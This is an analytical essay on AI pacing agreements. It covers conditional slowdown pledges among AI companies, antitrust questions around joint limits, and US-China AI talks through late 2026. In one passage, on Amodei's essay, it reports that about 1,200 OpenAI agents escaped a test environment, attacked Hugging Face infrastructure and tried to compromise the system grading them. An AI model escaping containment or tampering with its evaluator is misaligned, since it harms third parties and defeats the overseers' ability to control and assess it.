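Both proposals allow withdrawal when extraordinary events threaten a country's supreme interests, but on very different terms. Finke proposes four months' notice, to match the quickest data-centre build, so that a country could respond before a newly equipped outsider overtook it. The short notice also makes it easier to threaten to leave whenever the parties renegotiate the cap. A threat by one major power could reopen the terms, since its departure would probably end the agreement for everyone. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stated that one member's withdrawal would end the treaty for all, and Japan's notice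 in 1934 did so two years later.

Scher and colleagues would require a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving and, during that time, to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A small state would lose a great deal by leaving under these terms. But if the United States or China refused to comply, the other would have to choose between letting it leave and using force against a nuclear power. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite years of sanctions. Harsh exit terms can also delay signing, because a government that expects its view of AI to change has more reason to refuse a commitment it cannot easily leave. To make withdrawal harder, Scher and colleagues suggest switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, though both would have to accept that vulnerability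 before the agreement began.

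## AI companies that will slow down only if others do

Several AI companies have said that they would slow down if their competitors did too. The promise resembles a minimum-participation clause, which brings a treaty into force only once enough states have joined. But the companies haven't signed a shared text. They announce their conditions separately and then watch each other. Whether a company means its condition sincerely or uses it to stall, it keeps developing AI until another company slows down.

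### How a condition can stop everyone

Suppose that four companies each need a certain number of competitors to slow down before they will.

| Company | Competitors it needs | Competitors it needs if A grows more cautious |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 |

With the original numbers, A slows down by itself. B needs one competitor to slow down, so it joins A, and then C and D follow in turn. If A also needs one competitor, no company slows down, even though only A's requirement has changed, and only by one. All four would still sign a joint agreement to slow down, because each would then have three competitors doing the same.

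The companies in this example act in good faith, but a company can also exaggerate how many competitors must slow down before it will. Suppose A and B have slowed down, and C says it needs three competitors to do so when two would be enough. For C, a year in which all four companies hold back is worth 4 more than a year of open racing, and a year in which only A and B hold back is worth 6 more. A and B will speed up again if nobody joins them within six months.

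If C joins at once and D follows, C gets 2 over those six months. If C races on and joins at the last moment, it gets 3. But if C misjudges how long the others will wait, and the slowdown collapses and takes two years to restore, C loses 8. C gains by waiting only if the chance of that mistake is below one in eight.

If all the companies sign an agreement at the same time, none has to go first, so a company that says it will slow down only if others do can no longer stall by waiting for them. Joint signing also tests whether that company is sincere, because if its only condition is that others slow down too, it has no reason to refuse.

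A company that promises to slow down once its competitors do can easily stall by claiming that they haven't, because pace is hard to observe. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, finds that voluntary commitments to delay can last if competitors can see them and detect any breach.

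### Conditions in company safety policies

In April 2025, OpenAI added a condition of this kind to its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on safeguards for dangerous capabilities. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. Its stated reason is that such a release would raise the danger to the world and limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could reduce it.

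OpenAI may use the provision only after confirming that the danger has really changed. It must announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, which is a weak requirement if that developer has almost none. If every company adopted the same provision, a single reckless release could give all of them grounds to relax their safeguards, the reverse of the four-company chain.

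In February 2026, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had committed it to stop building larger models, or to hold back new ones, whenever its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. According to Qi, the revision dropped that commitment, and chief scientist Jared Kaplan explained that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival labs kept advancing. Anthropic thus went from committing to slow down alone to requiring that some competitors slow down too, like company A in the example.

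Kaplan's argument is strongest for a mid-ranked company, whose absence would hardly affect the others. It is weaker for a leader, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model only the more capable firm's position creates danger. A leader's pause therefore provides some safety until a rival catches up.

Amodei (2026) makes a different promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He believes AI can be built safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This condition does not depend on competitors, but Anthropic alone judges whether it has been met. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain why he expects to notice in time.

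### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI had lost control of a group of AI agents during a test in July. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that about 1,200 agents escaped their test environment. Hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the agents tried to compromise the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet.

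His plan had three steps, each needing more cooperation than the one before:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
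3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Starting with evaluators makes sense in the four-company example, because a company can act on a competitor's slowdown only if it can confirm the slowdown. Amodei also wrote that companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. With the seven-month lead that Finke uses, they could gain about seven months, less than the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for. To gain that much time in the second step, they would need a larger lead or Chinese participation. Amodei proposed to protect the lead through tighter chip controls and stronger measures against the theft and copying of models.

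The other companies replied within two days. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the order of the replies on the Saturday. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right" after about an hour. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 pm and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote in the evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work, and pointed to his recent proposal for an industry-wide standards body.

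Microsoft's Satya Nadella followed on Sunday, when The Indian Express quoted him as backing independent auditors and mechanisms "to make this more than just talk". He also wanted both closed and open-source models to thrive, and did not want a few entities in control.

These endorsements did not specify how much to slow down. Musk soon narrowed his, adding that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would do little about Amodei's first concern, because a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

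President Trump quickly rejected the idea and on 14 September called it a "sick conspiracy". Three days later, Grech (2026) noted in *Dario Is Right* that neither Altman nor Musk had since defended the position they had endorsed.

### Whether the companies needed an antitrust waiver

Amodei wrote that the government would have to issue a narrow waiver of competition law for certain safety conversations. Altman replied on 13 September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before beginning. His policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

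The two men were partly talking about different activities. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement among competitors that only restricts output as illegal, whatever its purpose. They judge many other collaborations by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a collective promise to slow capability development could count as an agreement to restrict output. Courts see joint safety research very differently if each company still sets its own timetable.

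Altman's position on evaluators and safety standards was therefore fairly safe, while Amodei had reason to worry about a joint speed limit. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller likewise argues that companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. In April, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cited a report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already working together against Chinese copying of their models. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division would not discuss that work, but said his staff monitored collaboration in AI.

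On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. If a court accepted this theory, even the step-by-step route in the four-company example would be legally risky, because saying "we will if you will" would count as an agreement.

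The government did not offer AI companies an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, and the administration called the request "moat-digging" (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

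The missing waiver is an obstacle to a joint cap on training, but it does not explain why a company has not admitted evaluators or delayed its own model, since neither needs a competitor's consent. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, made a similar point when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that demanding a preferred regulatory framework as a condition for doing so "will look like blackmail".

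### What the companies had done by December

| Company | Reply in September | Action by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Made the proposal | Began working with embedded evaluators; delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks; signed the White House accord |
| OpenAI | Agreed, and promised to admit evaluators | Had already paused GPT-6 Astra's training for just over two weeks; admitted evaluators; postponed its share offering; signed the accord |
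| Google DeepMind | Agreed with the direction | Had proposed an industry standards body; Google signed the accord |
| SpaceXAI | Agreed, but expected research to continue | Musk signed the accord |
| Microsoft | Backed auditors and wider participation | Announced a code of conduct for its own models; did not sign the accord |

Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed work without making the delay depend on a competitor. OpenAI paused after its own agents escaped and before Amodei published his essay, so it was responding to the accident rather than to his offer. Its largest planned training run was also reportedly on hold in mid-September. Anthropic's delay came after the essay and went beyond the only step it had promised to take alone, which involved evaluators. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him explaining that the company used the time to improve the model's security and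 alignment.

Companies signed the White House accord of 29 September jointly, as the four-company example requires, but it did not limit anyone's pace. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they could later use those meetings to negotiate a limit. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

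The labs have only partly kept their promise of evaluators, which needed the least cooperation. thezvi welcomes the access the labs have given evaluators but finds that it falls short of an employee's, because the labs also want to protect their intellectual property. The limited access makes it harder for a competitor to rely on the evaluators' reports when deciding whether to slow down.

### Whether a call for limits is a bid for advantage

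A company can also seek an advantage by proposing a limit. In March 2023 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Musk signed the letter, which came out about two weeks after he incorporated X.AI, the company that became xAI.

The letter's limit would have suited a new competitor. OpenAI would have had to stop at GPT-4, while xAI, which had no model yet, could have caught up. But Musk had warned about AI for years, and many of the other signatories had no AI company to protect. He may also have founded xAI because he expected the letter to fail. Signing required little sacrifice from him in either case, so we can infer almost nothing about his motives from his signature.

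Amodei's critics argue that a slower pace would protect Anthropic's lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in a pause because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. By 2026, the models had become more dangerous and Anthropic had taken the lead, so the timing of his change of mind fits both genuine concern and self-interest.

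Critics argue that limits could help incumbents. An audit costing $50 million would be trivial for a company worth more than a trillion dollars but could ruin a start-up. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, cites the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Ferguson's suspicion of combining regulation with an exemption follows from this. Companies that agree to slow down normally risk losing customers to newcomers, but strict entry rules would keep newcomers out.

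Aidan Gomez, head of the smaller AI company Cohere, called the proposal "a cartel by any other name". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* also alleges that METR, one of the evaluators Amodei favours, has ties to Anthropic.

Supporters reply that Anthropic's leaders have held these views for years and have lost money by acting on them. When Sacks accused the company of regulatory capture in 2025, Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that its leaders' fears were sincere. Amodei lists choices that cost Anthropic money, including delaying the release of its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the costs were substantial, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of these choices.

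Anthropic's record on state law is mixed. It shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law, which would have suited the company. But in his November essay, Amodei argued that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm. He may have wanted this all along, or he may have been responding to the criticism.

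The details of a limit would help to separate the two explanations. A rule that applies only to the most capable models burdens Anthropic more than Cohere, whereas a licence for every developer would favour Anthropic. Accepting evaluators chosen by the government or by competitors would also count in the company's favour. The best evidence would be whether Anthropic still supported limits after losing its lead, because a company that wants them only as protection would then have much less reason to support them.

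Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant party. If he would, the real obstacle is getting other countries to join; otherwise, Anthropic is in deadlock over a pause, and no promise from its rivals would change its position.

### How companies differ from states

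A government can impose a limit on companies, whereas no higher authority can make the United States or China accept one. A legal limit works like the joint signature in the four-company example, but a company cannot block it by refusing to sign. It also avoids most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement. Amodei wrote that regulating all American frontier companies is the most effective method, because it reaches those unwilling to cooperate.

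A company that wants to stall must therefore delay the law as well as the agreement. It can delay the law by offering voluntary measures that make legislation seem unnecessary. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. In September members of Congress were pressing for action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause. The threat of a harsher law makes going without an agreement worse for the companies, but the threat is weak while the president opposes limits.

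Investors make stalling easier, because they punish a company for delaying its models but not for delaying an agreement. At a discount rate of 10 percent, pushing all future profits back by six weeks would lower a company's value by about 1 percent. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly the value Hot Air reports for Anthropic at its share offering, that is about $16 billion. Losing the lead in those weeks could cost far more. Altman said OpenAI would be better off doing its safety work as a private company, but it was still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. A limit that covers every competitor reduces the danger of losing the lead, so investors should object to it less than to a company slowing down alone.

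Governments can still choose the wrong limit. Qi models two firms that rush to release first and a regulator that makes them wait after they declare an AI model finished. If they would otherwise have released it in month 12, a three-month wait leads them to declare it finished in month nine. They still release it in month 12, but with three months less work on it. The result assumes that development stops during the wait and that more development makes an AI model safer. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would instead delay a new model's use in building its successor, leaving time for more safety work. But companies would still have a reason to start the wait as early as possible, so the law would have to define when a model counts as finished.

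## Talks between the United States and China, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China have discussed AI on and off since late 2023. They have agreed to keep humans in charge of some military decisions, to warn each other about serious incidents and to keep talking. Neither has publicly offered the other a limit on AI development, so it is hard to prove that either is stalling. Better evidence is what each government has refused, asked for and built in the meantime.

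### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

On 15 November 2023 President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their officials would hold talks on the risks of AI, but did not settle what the talks would cover. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the safety of advanced systems and the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation turned the talks to export controls and objected to American restrictions on China's technology industry. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* records that the Americans called the discussions "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The two sides agreed on no measures and set no date for a second round.

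The meeting may have failed because of a poor choice of delegates rather than stalling. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) put some of the blame on the make-up of the delegations, and want each country to send senior officials together with technical experts. A government could send the wrong people on purpose to cause delay, but a ministry holding its first meeting of this kind could easily do so by mistake.

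At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They gave up little by agreeing, since neither had announced any plan to give that decision to a machine. The agreement also left out the rest of nuclear command, including the early-warning systems that would shape what a president believes during an attack. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun considers a complete ban on AI in these systems unrealistic and proposes that the two countries divide nuclear decisions into steps and look for red lines that both can accept.

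Little followed for the next 18 months. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* links the lack of progress to China's determination to narrow the American lead. Washington had also lost interest. An official from the outgoing administration told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that he had urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue, but they "didn't seem particularly interested in it".

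### The Beijing summit of May 2026

The talks resumed because the same AI model alarmed both governments. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, which it kept from the public so that hackers could not exploit it. Within weeks American and Chinese officials were quietly exploring an emergency channel. Neither government had to concede anything for the talks to resume.

According to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*, one of the early proposals came from China, which wanted formal talks with Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, heading the American side and Liao Min, a vice minister of finance, heading its own. Expectations were low, partly because neither official's agency specializes in AI.

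Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May and agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol, mainly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminal hackers. He said Washington would discuss guardrails "because the Chinese are substantially behind us", though he also described their industry as very advanced (The Sun Daily, *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks*, 2026). His remark suggests he thought the American lead put Washington in a good position to negotiate.

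The leaders did not settle the dispute over chips. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said during the visit that export controls were "not a major topic of discussion", according to an article from Fudan University. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang judged that the summit had produced almost nothing on science and technology. The new dialogue did not meet until September.

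### New York and Washington, September 2026

Eight days before that meeting, Amodei published his call for a slower pace, and both governments rejected it almost at once. On 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Trump called the fears a "hoax" the same day, as Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports.

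Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, and they agreed to create a formal dialogue and an "incident line". Bessent then said he wanted the two sides to agree on what the leading dangers were, and named uncontrollable agents, non-state actors and cyberattacks, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

The leaders confirmed these plans at their Washington summit, which ended on 25 September. They also extended their tariff truce, due to expire on 10 November, to 10 January 2027. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

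The day after the summit, Trump ruled out a slowdown, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the American lead was a year or more and that he was not looking to open the technology up to China.

### The chip rule and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent made the most detailed American proposal so far. In a New York speech covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He added that they should have no illusions about their differences.

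Six days later the Commerce Department announced new restrictions on China's access to American chips. Chinese companies had been renting computing power abroad, particularly in Malaysia, that they could not buy for use at home. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that this limit equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It also estimates that rented computing makes up about a fifth of China's total supply and a third of what Chinese developers can use to train their most advanced models. By its estimate, each tenth of the rented computing that the rule stops would delay China's growth in computing power by a little over a month by the end of 2028. At that rate, stopping about half of it would delay China by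 roughly six months.

According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the two leaders' consensus, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. Xi still went to the airport on 18 November to welcome Trump, much as Soviet leaders received Nixon in 1972 despite the US mining of Haiphong.

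When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said their countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later described an understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That covers more decisions than the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons, but Udinmwen notes that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough.

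On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", because super intelligence, his preferred name for AI, "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, how they would apply or when the two sides would negotiate them. The incident channel was not yet working in mid-November. The governments had promised another session of the AI dialogue by the end of November, but neither appears to have published an account of one.

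### AI on the trade agenda

The AI dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Bessent and He lead it under the existing economic and trade consultation mechanism, through which they held the first session in September. China's commerce ministry lists the agreement on AI among the results of that round of trade talks.

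The officials who discuss AI in this dialogue also negotiate over tariffs, farm purchases and minerals, which should make a package deal easier to arrange. But American officials kept chip controls off the agenda, so China could not use these talks on AI risks to ask for the trade concession it had raised in Geneva.

MacCarthy and Schonander support this separation. They want the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices that excludes export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Otherwise a dispute over chips could interrupt useful work on cyberattacks, much as chips intruded on the Geneva talks. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby takes the opposite view in Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*, arguing that Washington should consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact. The better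 approach depends on the goal. Both governments already want an incident channel, so neither has to offer concessions to get one. China would probably refuse a compute cap without something in return, and chips are the most obvious thing the United States could offer.

The United States wants rare earths from China, and China wants chips. If they exchanged these in the trade forum, the United States would have less to offer later in return for a limit on AI. Such an exchange may not happen soon, because Treasury Secretary Bessent cannot easily promise looser export controls. ChinaTalk reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the November rule, but the Commerce Department decides on licences and enforcement.

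The truce gives the trade talks a deadline of 10 January, but it is probably a weak one. The two governments have already extended it once, so each can expect the other to accept another extension, as negotiators did in the Uruguay Round. They could also bargain over the chip rule after that date. The public can comment on the rule until 18 January, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), and existing suppliers have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February, to get licences.

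If the truce fails, the AI dialogue could fail too, since the same officials run both. In early December the two governments were arguing about an American warning to companies over new Chinese regulations. Sky News Arabia (2026) reports that the United States also accuses China of breaking its promise to ease supplies of rare earths, and that China has suspended some of its export restrictions until January. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

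### The American record

The four tests for stalling are how a party responds to better terms, whether it refuses a standstill, what it builds during the talks, and whether it makes a new demand each time the other side meets one.

When Trump refused to slow down in September, he said that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead. He did not object to any particular terms, and redesigning a limit would not answer his objection unless the new design also protected the American lead. This looks more like deadlock than holding out for better terms.

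His announcement of joint guardrails complicates that judgement. He had reported no new Chinese concession on AI, but a growing number of technology outages at home had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. If the outages changed his mind, he had come to see the danger as greater, and his earlier refusal was at least partly sincere. But the guardrails may not limit development, in which case he has not changed his position.

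Bessent's proposals to exchange model-testing methods and incident notices are some evidence that Washington is not stalling. A government that wanted to keep limits impossible to verify would avoid sharing its testing methods, because a later agreement could use them. Incident notices could also help each side learn of a loss of control in time to respond. But the United States could adopt both measures while giving up little of its lead, since neither would require it to slow work on its next model or accept rules to prevent the accidents it reports.

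Neither government has formally proposed a standstill on AI development. Trump's remark about brakes suggests he would have refused one in September. Bessent said the same week that American developers "can slow down anytime they want to", so the administration was leaving restraint to the companies. The tariff truce shows both governments can accept a temporary freeze in another dispute, but they have not tried one that covers chips or large training runs.

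The United States kept building data centres throughout the talks. ChinaTalk cites a forecast of 56 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity by the end of 2026. At the November press conference, Trump promised to keep pushing for construction and said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad.

The chip rule also improves Washington's bargaining position. In the earlier sprint example, each side would get 20 without a limit and 50 with one. Suppose a chip rule lowers China's no-deal payoff by 10 and the American one by 2, through lost sales. The American payoff from an agreement then rises to 54 and the Chinese payoff falls to 46. These numbers are invented. The rule would also help the United States in a race that never ended in an agreement, so it is not evidence of whether Washington intends to sign one.

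The United States has made few public demands of China on AI that it could meet, so the test of changing demands provides almost no evidence about whether the United States is stalling.

### The Chinese record

China's rejection of Amodei's proposal is weak evidence that it would reject every limit. The proposal combined a slowdown with tighter chip controls against China, so accepting it would have meant endorsing a plan to keep China behind. Nobody has publicly offered China a slowdown with looser controls.

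Some Chinese objections go further. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao wanted regulation to make systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. More chips would not resolve that objection. Gao advises the government but does not speak for it.

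Xi has sounded more worried. At the World AI Conference in July, he called for measures "to forestall loss of control", as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the AI race, so it has a reason to select the most encouraging statements. But in its updated safety framework, China's internet regulator also stresses the need to monitor whether AI might advance beyond human control, and warns that AI could make cyberattacks easier to scale.

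These policies make it harder to argue that Beijing sees no danger, but they do not commit it to developing AI more slowly. A developer can monitor its systems closely and still build more capable ones as fast as it can. Xi's call for human control concerns how people use AI, and China could meet it without giving up any computing power.

China also wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. But it welcomed direct talks with Washington and proposed a structure for them. It has not insisted on a UN treaty before accepting any limit, a condition that would give many more governments a chance to delay limits.

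China has become more flexible about chips as a condition for talks. Its delegation turned the Geneva meeting to export controls, but in 2026 China accepted a dialogue and an incident channel without a concession on chips. It went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting three days after Washington announced the new rule. If China had been withholding cooperation to get chips, this would have been an obvious time to cancel. But it gave up little by attending, since nobody in the talks had asked it to limit anything.

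Chinese companies evidently wanted Nvidia's H200 chips, even if they ordered few for use at home after Washington allowed sales to China under licence. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and American officials returned the applications without acting on them. Under the test of changing demands, Bessent's complaint of a "paucity of orders" could therefore give the misleading impression that the demand for chips was a pretext.

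China has also been adding computing capacity. At sites in Malaysia and Indonesia whose tenants are probably Chinese, capacity grew by the equivalent of about 700,000 H100 chips between January and October 2026. This growth is consistent with China delaying an agreement to gain strength, but Chinese companies would need the same capacity to compete for customers or to prepare for tighter American controls.

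### Which explanation fits the evidence

If the United States is stalling while it leads, it must expect better terms later. The chip rule and Trump's confidence in the American lead support this explanation. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, argues in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. But a leader usually gains most from an early freeze. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) cites a Stanford report that put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March. If that gap is still narrowing, delay weakens the American position. The United States gains by waiting only if its advantage in chips starts to widen the gap again.

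That narrowing gap, China's growing computing capacity and its rejection of a slowdown would be consistent with China stalling as the follower. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) also believe that American curbs push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If so, China would lose less by waiting. The main evidence against this explanation is that China has not blocked any limit that the United States was willing to accept. China could also wait too long, because a pause may become unenforceable once the follower catches up in computing power, as in Gan's model.

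Both sides may think time favours them. Trump says the United States leads by at least a year, while the same Chinese commentators claim that Washington sought talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. If both are waiting because they expect to be in a stronger position next year, at least one of them is mistaken.

Deadlock best explains the lack of any limit on development. The two governments rejected a slowdown on the same day in September, and neither named terms for accepting one. Trump's remark in November that "whoever wins SI wins" implies that he sees little value in an agreement that leaves the race undecided, and Gao's statement implies something similar on the Chinese side. Deadlock does not explain the incident channel or the exchange on testing, but those measures leave both countries free to race. The two governments could therefore be cooperating sincerely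 on accidents while each would rather have no agreement than accept any limit on its progress.

Distrust of inspection explains the kind of promises the two countries have made. None of their agreements since 2023 lets one country examine the other's models or data centres. Trump does not want to open American technology to China. A Chinese expert quoted by AI Safety in China wants mutual exchanges on safety incidents and testing, but says China would not join review or compliance frameworks that the United States alone defines. Inspection may well become the main obstacle later, but so far neither government has offered a limit that the other refused because of inspection, so there has been no trial like the one the limited test ban provided in 1963.

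Domestic politics explains much of the timing, especially in Washington. The change of president interrupted the dialogue in 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours selling American chips to China, while Bessent takes a harder line. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Bessent was frustrated by the Commerce Department's delays in restricting some of Nvidia's chips. Trump put off tougher limits and said he did not want to insult China just before he arrived. A Chinese negotiator could easily mistake this disagreement for a deliberate strategy of offering cooperation while tightening controls.

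Less is known about the debates inside the Chinese government. Mint notes that Beijing treats AI as a tool for economic growth and global power, so officials who wanted a slower pace would have to argue against a national priority. Their case would be easier to make if they could show a gain in return, such as access to chips.

Trump may soon find it harder to offer that access. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes William Yang of the International Crisis Group, who expects Democrats to press for stricter chip controls when the new Congress takes office in January. If Trump wants to trade chip access for a limit on AI, he has a reason to make the offer in Miami. China has a reason to accept it there, unless it expects its own chip industry to make the offer unnecessary.
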